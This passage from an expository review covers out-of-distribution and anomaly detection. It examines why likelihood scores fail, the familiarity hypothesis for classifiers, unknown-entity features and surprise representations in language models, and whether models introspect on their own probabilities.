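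Nalisnick and colleagues thought that their models captured "low-level statistics rather than high-level semantics". Consistent with this, Zhang and Wischik report that a model restricted to small patches of an image gives unfamiliar images about the same likelihood as a full model does. In terms of sense (b), the score is sensitive to contrast and smoothness but hardly to what the picture shows.

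However, the model may represent more than its score reflects. An average CIFAR-10 photograph has a surprisal of about 10,600 bits. Knowing which of the ten kinds of object it shows can reduce that by at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. So even if a model represented the subject of every picture perfectly, its score would consist almost entirely of pixel detail.

### Two repairs and their assumptions

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a typicality test, which checks whether scores are close to the average for the training data. If photographs average about 3.46 bits per dimension, a score of 2.39 is suspicious because it is too low. The test detected out-of-distribution data in several cases where likelihood alone had failed.

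The typicality test assumes that anomalies have an unusual *amount* of surprisal, though it needs no theory of what they look like. That assumption could easily fail. Reducing an image's contrast lowers its surprisal, so increasing the contrast of the house numbers would presumably bring many of them into the normal range, even though they would still be house numbers.

The other repair uses a likelihood ratio. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA sequences from bacteria that were missing from a classifier's training data. They found that background statistics of the whole population strongly affected the likelihood, so they tried to cancel them. As Zhang and Wischik explain the method, it treats an input as a background part and a meaningful part that arise independently, so the input's probability is the product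 of their probabilities. A second model learns from copies of the normal data, altered to keep the background but destroy the meaningful part. Both models should give the background about the same probability, so dividing one model's probability for the input by the other's cancels it. The method beat existing ones on the DNA data and also significantly improved results on images.

This repair assumes that the anomaly lies in the part of the input that the alteration destroys. Zhang and Wischik would accordingly define the semantics of normal data as whatever features the comparison data lack. The person who chooses the alteration therefore also chooses what can count as an anomaly. A ratio built to ignore backgrounds may well miss a scratched camera lens. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) classes a change of background or sensor as a covariate shift and new kinds of object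 as a semantic shift. It also examines differences within each type, because those too can affect the appropriate response.

### Ordinary tables of data

The reversal seems to be rare in tabular data, such as records of patients' age and blood pressure. Kim and colleagues used a normalizing flow, the family of models that includes Glow, to rank items by likelihood alone in all 47 tabular datasets from ADBench, a public benchmark. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, higher than that of thirteen other detectors, the best of which averaged 0.836. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.465), and below 0.6 on only five.

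They also propose counting a dataset as a failure only if most rival detectors beat the likelihood score and every one that beats it does so by a clear margin. No tabular dataset qualified. On yeast, seven rivals did better, but one of them by only 0.0002, and eight of the thirteen scored below 0.5 themselves. The definition is rather lenient, since a single near-tie keeps a dataset from counting as a failure. The margins they mainly used, 0.3 to 0.6, also exceeded the largest lead any rival had on any tabular dataset, 0.166. They still found no failures with margins as small as 0.002, but the count of one reversal in 47 is better evidence because it does not depend on the rivals.

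Part of their explanation is that tables usually have far fewer dimensions than images. The coins show why this matters, because each flip of the two-headed coin is 0.317 bits less surprising than an average flip of the 90% coin, and these differences add up. If ties count as half, the AUROC for telling the two coins apart by surprisal is 0.45 after one flip, 0.17 after ten and about 0.00001 after a hundred. Kim and colleagues saw a similar trend when they compressed images. A flow trained on CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, had an AUROC of 0.084 against house numbers when they kept 1,024 components of each image, and 0.349 when they kept 30. Using fewer dimensions reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since 0.349 is still worse than guessing.

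The other part is that neighbouring pixels are strongly related, while the columns of a table tend to vary more independently. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 11 independent ways, or 0.4% of their 3,072 dimensions, compared with 81% for one of the tables. Kim and colleagues name genomic data as an exception among tables.

The study also covered ten collections of images and texts that a network had already converted into lists of features. Likelihood beat all the competing deep-learning methods on nine of the ten, with an AUROC of 0.953 for CIFAR-10. But on the five text collections its AUROC ranged from about 0.50 to 0.76, so it sometimes did little better than guessing even when it beat the other methods. The study is good evidence that the house-number result doesn't apply to all density models, but it gives less reason to trust the scores on text.

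### Four reasons for one score

Text can be improbable for very different reasons. The figures in the examples below are invented, and the odd word in each has a probability of 1 in 16,384.

| Text | What is odd | Surprisal of the odd word | Entropy just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcle?" | A typo | 14 bits | 3 bits |
| "Please deliver it to Ms Featherstonehaugh" | A rare surname | 14 bits | 10 bits |
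| "The capital of France is Tokyo" | A false claim | 14 bits | 1 bit |
| "Someone is about to clean a cloud" | An impossible event | 14 bits | 5 bits |

A surprisal threshold treats all four alike. Comparing surprisal with entropy, as G. and Lindsey do, identifies the surname as fairly ordinary, because many names could follow "Ms". It also ranks the false claim as far more unusual than the impossible event, but only because the sentence about France allowed so few other endings. A false claim can also have low surprisal, as when a customer who ordered something on Monday writes "I ordered it on Tuesday".

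Surprisal also depends on how a statement is written. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* discusses "surface form competition", in which variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS" split the probability of a single answer. If a model puts 95% of its probability on "Paris" and 1% on "PARIS", writing the answer in capitals raises its surprisal from 0.07 to 6.6 bits, although it is equally correct.

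### Changes of background and changes of meaning

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested whether the way a text is unusual affects which detector works. They divided a text's features into semantic features, which help determine the answer to a task, and background features, which don't. If the task is to decide whether a review is favourable, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features, while "movie" and "book" are background features. A background shift changes the background features, for example from film reviews to restaurant reviews. A semantic shift brings in new answers, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

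The study compared the perplexity from GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, with the confidence of a classifier trained on the task. Perplexity did better on 11 of 12 pairs of datasets with a background shift, and classifier confidence did better on both pairs with a semantic shift. Perplexity responds to every feature of the text, while a classifier's training does little to make it respond to features that don't affect its answer. Only two pairs tested semantic shift, but simulations with artificial data, where the true probabilities were known, showed the same pattern.

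They then tried examples that other researchers had designed to expose weaknesses. Several came from altering MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Normal text | Other text | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
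| Sentence pairs | Pairs with one misspelt word | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs with "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

The bottom two rows show the same failure in text that the house numbers show in images. Repetition is easy to predict, so repeating a phrase five times lowers the perplexity, just as a flat colour lowers the surprisal of an image. The antonym examples are also repetitive, because the second sentence copies most of the first. The misspelling result shows that a typo can raise the surprisal of a word without making the whole text stand out. A typo that adds 12 bits to a 25-token message raises the average by only about half a bit per token.

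Arora and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word counts, using examples of the odd texts. Its AUROC was at least 0.97 on all three sets of altered sentence pairs, so the word counts contained enough information to detect these changes, but perplexity did not measure it.

A correct flag is also a poor guide to whether the change will hurt a classifier's accuracy. Perplexity separated film reviews from reviews of businesses almost perfectly, yet the classifier trained on film reviews was slightly more accurate on the business reviews (94.4% compared with 93.8%). On another pair of datasets, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.946, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points.

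### Impossible, improbable or nonsense

Sentence probability is still not a reliable guide in larger models, but these models do seem to contain better information. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. They used four categories of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because that sentence makes no sense.

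Researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, such as baking a cake inside a freezer or inside a sigh, and recorded the model's activations at the full stop. For every two categories, they subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction in the activations. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

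The new pairs came from other datasets and were odd in other ways, such as a baby born with wings or a laptop that buys a teacher. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did as well as or better than sentence probability on every combination of categories tested, sometimes by a wide margin. The difference was clearest on sentences designed to mislead. For example, a traveler could fund scientific research and a microscope could not, but "microscope" fits the topic better. In pairs like this, sentence probability was systematically higher for the nonsensical sentence, while the directions usually ranked the sensible one higher.

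Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. These are some of the predictions for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google:

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
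| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the prediction from directions used three numbers per sentence and the prediction from probability used only one. But three random directions also did worse, so the extra numbers can't explain the whole difference.

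It is less certain that the models use these directions. When the team added the directions to two models' activations during text generation, the continuations changed roughly as intended. Without the change, the models completed "Someone fed the child with a" with a spoon or a bottle of milk. They completed it with a song or a video game under the "impossible" direction, and with a smile under the "inconceivable" one. Other examples failed, and "Someone hit the ball with a" still produced "bat" under the "inconceivable" direction. The team calls this evidence preliminary. They compared the results only with unaltered models, and a large enough change in any direction might produce odd sentences.

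This is good evidence for sense (b), and it partly supports (a), because the directions distinguish kinds of oddity that a single probability mixes together. But a direction that marks cleaning a cloud as impossible doesn't record the reason, that a cloud has no surface to clean. The researchers also needed sentences with known categories to find the directions, so the result doesn't show that a model could report the category itself.

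### Similar predictions from different networks

*Surprisal is Not a Theory* compared how three small language models compute their predictions. The final probabilities from two of them, Pythia-160M and GPT-2, had a correlation of 0.92. To examine the earlier layers, the researchers used the "logit lens", which converts each layer's activations into predicted words as if that layer were the last.

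The top predictions from intermediate layers differed greatly among the three models. In one test, the models had to continue a sentence about the ecosystem of Easter Island that broke off after "was suffering from the effects of". An early layer of Pythia mostly gave strings of brackets and punctuation, while GPT-2's early layers gave common words such as "the" and "a". A middle layer of RoBERTa already predicted "contamination" and "colonialism". Over 2,398 such sentence openings, the share of real words among the top predictions rose steeply and then levelled off in Pythia, stayed fairly high in GPT-2, and dipped in the middle layers of RoBERTa.

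Some of this may come from the logit lens itself. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table of numbers to read words in and write them out, while Pythia uses a separate table for each. The paper suggests this is why the lens produces gibberish from Pythia's early layers, which may contain useful information that the lens can't decode. The paper didn't test anomalies either, but it shows that close agreement between two models' probabilities is weak evidence that the models computed them in the same way.

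A surprisal score therefore doesn't show why an input is improbable, but the network that produced it may contain much more information than the score. The amount seems to depend partly on the network's size. Lepori and colleagues got mixed results from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, where sentence probability was sometimes the better guide.

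## Can a detector work just by missing what is familiar?

An image classifier trained to recognise only dogs, birds and trains will often flag a photograph of a teapot as unusual. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) suggest in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that this happens because the features that normally signal a dog, a bird or a train are all weak in the photograph, which lowers the classifier's score. On this account, the classifier does not have to represent the teapot, or even the fact that something new is there.

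### How missing features lower a score

A typical classifier turns an image into a list of activations, each of which measures roughly how strongly some learned pattern is present. For every class, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get the class's logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. Dietterich and Guyer start from a 2021 finding by Vaze and colleagues that the highest logit is also a good anomaly score. The lower it is, the more likely the image shows an unfamiliar kind of object.

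In an invented example, the logit for "dog" is the sum of three features, each with a weight of 1, and a detector flags any image whose highest logit is below 5.

| Photograph | Fur | Floppy ears | Muzzle | Highest logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Passes, correctly |
| A teapot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Flagged, correctly |
| A dog mostly hidden by a sofa | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Flagged, wrongly |
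| A dog beside a teapot | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Passes, wrongly |

The last two rows are the failures that the hypothesis predicts.

### Evidence for the hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. Images from the six known classes produced about ten activations above 1, while images from the other four produced about six. This fits the hypothesis, but the missing activations could have been responses to the background instead of the object.

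They checked this with photographs in which every object has a marked outline. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and sofas. Then, in each photograph of a known kind of object, they blurred only the object and recorded which activations changed. A "presence feature" weakened when the object was blurred, and an "absence feature" strengthened. A network can build an absence feature by subtracting an ordinary feature's activation from a large constant.

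In the photograph that scored as most novel, the logit fell below its average for known objects. Presence features that normally raise the logit accounted for 6.23 points of that drop, absence features that normally lower it accounted for 1.11, and the remaining presence and absence features accounted for 0.18. Across all 857 photographs of novel objects, the presence features that normally raise the logit explained nearly all the variation in the score.

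This is partly expected, because a feature with no weight for any class can't affect a logit. But a novel object could have lowered the logit by activating features that count against the known classes, and those features contributed almost nothing.

The hypothesis also implies that learning more specific features should improve detection. When the researchers trained a network on ten classes from CIFAR-100, the highest logit separated these from ten novel classes with an AUROC of 0.757. Adding 80 more training classes raised the AUROC to 0.886, even though the score still used only the original ten logits.

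Another prediction was that the highest logit would outperform Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations are from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much they normally vary. It did so by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 (0.883 compared with 0.597). However, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a harder benchmark, found that some form of Mahalanobis distance was best for six of eight networks, though by small margins. This counts against the prediction more than against the hypothesis, since Mahalanobis distance also compares an image with familiar ones.

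### Hidden objects and mixed scenes

Dietterich and Guyer tested whether hiding a familiar object causes false alarms by comparing blurred objects of known kinds with unblurred objects of novel kinds. The AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, so the detector could barely tell the two apart. Blurring is only a substitute for real obstruction, and 0.67 was not strong to begin with, but the drop is in the predicted direction.

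The other failure, which they argue for but do not test, occurs when a familiar object and a novel one appear together. The familiar object activates the usual features, so the highest logit stays high and the detector misses the novel object. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. This would help with a teapot beside a dog, but it requires an object finder that can locate kinds of objects it has never encountered.

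In a 1970 experiment, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats were later virtually blind to lines in the other direction. When an experimenter shook a rod held vertically, a cat raised with vertical lines chased it and one raised with horizontal lines ignored it. The unfamiliar rod produced no reaction in the second cat, whereas in a classifier the lack of activation can itself signal that an input is unusual.

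### Adding a score for new features

A detector that only checks whether familiar features are missing should fail to catch anomalies that have all of those features plus something new, such as a scratch on a manufactured part. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) adds a second score to try to catch them. The first score measures familiarity as the distance between an image's features and those of the two most similar normal training images. The second measures how much of the image the network's own computation leaves unexplained.

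They use a B-cos network for this, whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single linear transformation. Training pushes that transformation to line up with the parts of the image that drive the output, so it can serve as an explanation of the output. The novelty score is one minus the cosine of the angle between this explanation and the image. It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as the angle widens.

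The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.953 over eight benchmarks, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method. In a harder test, each normal class was tested against the class most easily confused with it. Adding the novelty score raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves, but left it at 0.83 for trucks against pickup trucks.

The main claim is that false negatives (missed anomalies) fall by up to 40%. This figure needs some caution because the discussion of the results attributes the same reduction to false positives. The researchers also used the correct answers to choose each threshold (an "oracle" threshold), which isn't possible in practice. The AUROC figures don't depend on a threshold, so they are better evidence that the second score helps.

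The novelty score still doesn't identify what is new. It too works by subtraction, measuring what remains after the familiar part is removed, but it does so closer to the original image. For small defects, the method can go beyond flagging the image and produce a picture that shows an operator where to look, but it doesn't provide a description such as "scratched".

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

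Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to the scores will fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers, because the scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those in the training data, while logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. The paper expands a position paper they published at the machine learning conference ICML.

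One experiment shows how features can fail. A network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so the two overlapped almost completely in its features, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the general problem of a classifier confidently mistaking a novel category for a similar known one.

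A detector that relies on logits can flag normal images and miss unusual ones. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has many images that fit several labels, such as a desk with a laptop on it. Classifiers label these with low confidence, although they are normal for ImageNet. Pictures of striped textures came from outside the collection, but classifiers labelled them with no less confidence than normal images.

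The same thing happened with text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on the MNLI sentence pairs, on two other datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal examples, the detector also accepted over 95% of examples from one dataset and over 92% from the other. Accepting 95% of all inputs at random would have worked about as well.

Some of these errors may be avoidable. The team trained a linear classifier on features from both normal and out-of-distribution inputs, although real detectors don't have access to the latter. They treated the errors this classifier still made as irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might avoid some of them. Irrelevant features caused another part of the error. Keeping only the most useful components improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But the components that best separated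 one outside dataset from ImageNet made detection of other datasets worse. Goodman's point about baggage applies here, because the respects in which inputs should be compared depend on the anomaly, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

They also examine several popular remedies:

- **Training on examples of outliers** improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on images that had changed in ways that didn't affect their correct label.
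- **Adding an "anything else" class** worked when the anomalies resembled the training examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles as outsiders but struggled with hamsters.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the model itself**, for instance by comparing several trained copies, fails in principle. With unlimited normal data this uncertainty disappears, although novel objects still exist.
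- **Using larger models** helped slowly. The largest one they tested still had over 5% irreducible error on a difficult dataset.

Generative models, which score an input's probability directly, have the problems with likelihood that the house numbers showed.

The criticism is convincing about what the scores mean, but a score can be useful even if it doesn't directly measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. The highest logit had an AUROC of 0.883 on CIFAR-10 because objects of a new kind often lack familiar features. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs may also be the wrong goal. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions. A classifier's uncertainty about its label is at least more relevant to whether its prediction is wrong than to whether the input is out-of-distribution.

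*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) replies directly to the position paper and calls the two sets of findings complementary. The study began with a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents. The supposedly novel class, memos, was in the detector's training data, so the detector had correctly scored memos as familiar. With memos removed from training, its AUROC was 0.911. Some reported detector failures may therefore be faults in the test.

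Correcting the fault did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to labelled anomalies had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without them closed the gap. For online discussions about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.882 and the detectors only 0.51 to 0.60. The gap was small for memos, where the classifier reached 0.985 and the best detector 0.937, so "not detectable" is too strong for that case.

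In other fields, the information needed to detect anomalies seems to be mostly missing. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that used no labelled anomalies had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, and probes trained on labelled examples averaged only about 0.54. Better image networks haven't solved the problem. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best detector built on a trained classifier accepted 64.4% of unknown images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of known ones.

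### Names a language model doesn't know

Language models can turn a lack of familiarity into a separate signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They examined the activations at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

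Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features responded to "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, to "Michael Joordan", and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features also responded more to songs released after the models' training data ended.

The team then tested whether the features affected behaviour. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names, and it sometimes declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced them slightly, and in one example the model invented an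 answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, which copy information from one position in a text to another. Some of them normally retrieve facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads give less weight to that position, even for names the model knew.

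The features had much less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening either feature shifted this answer only modestly. A model may therefore decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar without reliably reporting that the name is unfamiliar.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related circuit in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question. Recognising a name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default and let the model reply. The model therefore says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. Dietterich and Guyer describe the same arrangement for an absence feature, in which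 recognition subtracts from a constant signal. The model needs no separate detector for unfamiliar names, because they leave the default in place.

When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess. The suppression can also misfire without any interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he hadn't written. It probably recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal, but couldn't recall his papers. This closely resembles the dog beside the teapot, since the familiar name hides the unfamiliar part of the question. The account rests on a few prompts in one model from 2024, so other models may work differently.

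### Mismatch negativity

The human brain can also register an odd sound without attention and without any explanation of where it came from. When a person hears the same tone repeatedly, with an occasional tone of a different pitch, electrodes on the scalp pick up a change in voltage roughly 100 to 250 milliseconds after the odd tone begins. This response, known as mismatch negativity, was described by Risto Näätänen and colleagues in 1978. It occurs even when people ignore the sounds while reading or watching a silent film, and in some patients in a coma. The brain may still represent what is odd about the sound, though. The response also occurs when a pair of tones falls in pitch after many pairs that rose, even if the pitches themselves keep changing, which suggests that the brain tracks the rule. Some researchers think the response arises because the brain compares each sound with a prediction.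 Others think that neurons that respond to the repeated tone become less active, so a different tone produces a larger response because it activates neurons that the repetition hasn't affected.

### Which kinds of "why" are missing

The classifiers and language models in these studies can detect unusual inputs without a description of what is odd, sense (a). For example, the same feature responds to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling, and "Wilson Brown", a person who doesn't exist. The models can also work without knowledge of the process that produced the input, sense (c), since a teapot and a half-hidden dog can get the same low score. They don't need an account of why normal inputs are normal, sense (d), because a classifier can learn that dogs have fur and muzzles without learning why people photograph dogs.

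Sense (b), sensitivity to the odd property, is less clear. In the earlier example of a dog among cats, the detector responds to a lack of slit pupils, which is arguably part of what makes the dog unusual. But the teapot's spout and handle may have no effect on the score. A detector therefore doesn't need to be sensitive to the features an anomaly has, as long as it is sensitive to something the anomaly lacks. The network that learned only airplanes, cats and trucks failed on dogs for this reason. It could presumably tell cats from trucks without using pupil shape, so when a dog appeared, nothing the network relied on was missing.

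## Does a language model register its own surprise, and is that what it reports?

A language model can give a token a very low probability and keep no record, one step later, that the token was surprising. The probabilities come from the model's last operation, which converts the final layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 152,000 entries in the small model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes. A sampling procedure uses these scores to pick one token, and only that token goes back into the network as input.

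Suppose a customer of the shop types "where is my cloud?", and the chatbot's model had given "cloud" a probability of 1 in 16,384. A monitoring program that can read the output layer can record a surprisal of 14 bits. The network receives only the token "cloud", as it would have if the probability had been one half.

The network could still work out how surprising the token was. Its attention heads can read activations from earlier positions, but not the finished prediction, because each layer reads only what entered that same layer at those positions. The later layers often hold a draft of the prediction, though, and the model could compare that draft with the token that arrived. It could also estimate how well the token fits without using the draft. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes both routes and notes that such an estimate would help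 a model predict later text. Text that has been hard to predict so far will probably stay hard to predict.

### Finding surprise in the activations

G. and Lindsey looked for an estimate of this kind in Llama-3.1-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. They used both the base version, trained only to predict text, and the Instruct version, trained further as a chat assistant. For each token in a text, they calculated the surprisal from the model's prediction one position earlier and recorded the activations at the token itself. They then sorted the tokens into groups by surprisal and averaged the activations within each group.

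The average activations formed a smooth curve that ran in order from low surprise to high. If the activations held no information about surprise, the averages would have differed only by chance. The rest of the study relies on this curve as the internal representation of surprise.

Averaging removes most of what the tokens in a group don't share. A high-surprise group might contain typos, rare surnames and false claims, so its average shows roughly how surprising they were but not what was odd about them. The curve is therefore evidence about the size of the surprise, but not about a description of it (sense (a)). Lepori and colleagues found directions for impossible and nonsensical events, which suggests that the activations for a single token may well contain more.

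The position of the curve depended on where the text came from. When the Instruct model read web text, its directions for seven of the eight tracked quantities were similar to the base model's, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.74 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). When it produced its own chat answers, the cosines were all slightly or moderately negative.

The chat format could have caused this. In a control test, the model and format stayed the same, but text from a different model replaced the assistant's turns. The directions for the model's own text and for the substitute text were still nearly perpendicular. A surprise probe trained on web pages might therefore fail on the model's own answers.

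### Does surprise change what the model does?

Chat models are unusually certain of their next token when they continue their own text, so G. and Lindsey suspected that the model uses its representation of surprise. They measured a median entropy for the Instruct model of 0.02 nats in its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

Chat answers may be easier to predict than web pages, so this comparison alone proves little. The researchers therefore had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and then read all five sets of answers. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. The effect grew with model size, from almost nothing at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama, which had no training as an assistant, had nearly the same entropy on the Instruct version's answers as on other models'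 answers.

One possible explanation is that a model's own text contains few surprises, which makes the model more certain. Even on ordinary text, the base model's entropy fell as it wrote more with a sampler that favoured probable tokens, but stayed roughly flat with ordinary sampling.

They then measured the effect one token at a time. They took a fixed context, recorded the entropy of the model's prediction, added a single token and recorded the entropy of the next prediction. By repeating this with tokens from the most probable to the quite improbable, they found an approximately linear relationship:

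Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

- *H* is the entropy before the new token, and Δ*H* is the change in entropy after it.
- *S* is the surprisal of the new token, so (*S* − *H*)/*H* is its relative excess surprise, which is zero when *S* equals *H*.
- *a* is the sensitivity, or how strongly excess surprise changes the entropy.
- *β* is the change that occurs even when there is no excess surprise.

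For illustration, suppose *H* is 2 nats, *a* is 0.1 and *β* is 0. A token with a surprisal of 6 nats has a relative excess surprise of 2, so the entropy rises by 20%, to 2.4 nats. A token with a surprisal of 2 nats leaves the entropy at 2 nats. If *β* is −0.3 instead, the first token lowers the entropy to 1.8 nats and the second lowers it to 1.4 nats.

The researchers fitted the equation for the base model on web text, the Instruct model on web text, and the Instruct model at the start of a chat answer. The sensitivity to surprise, *a*, was similar in all three. The constant *β* was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat, which means that in a chat the model also becomes more certain when nothing surprising happens. Surprise therefore accounts for only part of the model's confidence in its own answers.

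The equation does not establish a cause either. Adding a different token also changes the sentence's meaning, and an unusual word may allow more possible continuations. The model's uncertainty could rise for that reason, even if the model has no internal estimate of surprise.

Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged. The researchers shifted the activations in the first 40 layers halfway from their overall average towards the average for a particular level of surprise. The model's uncertainty rose with shifts towards high surprise and fell with shifts towards low surprise. The fall is better evidence, because almost any disturbance might confuse a model and raise its uncertainty, but a random one is much less likely to make it more certain.

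They also steered along the directions that tracked the *entropy* of the model's own answers. If those directions controlled the output, a shift of 1 nat should have changed the output entropy by about 1 nat. It changed by 0.011 nats in chats and 0.035 nats on web text. Steering towards different levels of surprise, by contrast, changed the output entropy by roughly as much as the levels differed. The entropy test used a larger shift and fewer layers than the surprise test, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap.

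The surprise signal is therefore a good example of responding to an oddity without describing it. The steering vector contains no information about parcels, clouds or data formats, but it still changes how the model continues. How it does so is unknown, as G. and Lindsey acknowledge.

### Do a model's judgements follow its probabilities?

If a model could access its own surprise, its answers to questions about sentences should agree with the probabilities it gives those sentences. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and measured which sentence each model preferred, both from its answers to questions and from the probabilities it gave the sentences.

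The direct measure is the log probability of the first sentence minus that of the second, which is how much more surprising the second sentence is to the model. For the other measure, the researchers asked the model a question such as which sentence is better English, and compared the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". They asked each question of this kind twice, once with the sentences in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

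Both measures usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25. If two methods are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%. The correlation between the sizes of the two preferences did not exceed 0.25 for any model.

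A weak correlation could still reflect some access to the model's own probabilities. It could also arise because the model's answers and probabilities both reflect good English, in which case the answers would match another model's probabilities about as well. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether each model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage, although models did predict similar models better than dissimilar ones.

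A second experiment gave the models the easier task of choosing the better of two next words. The texts included Wikipedia passages, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no correct answer, so knowledge of good English could not make a model's answers match its probabilities. The researchers again found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

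This is a null result, and Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better. They also asked the models which sentence or word was better, not which one had surprised them more. A model could have answered correctly from its knowledge of grammar alone. The study shows that these judgements don't report the model's surprisal, but it doesn't rule out that a model could report it if asked or trained to.

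A newer test found that models' judgements were better than their probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested how 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families handle emphasis. If Mary gave her teacher one book and her friend another, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The test used 282 such pairs, gave the models the facts for each, and marked emphasis in several ways, including capitals and bold type.

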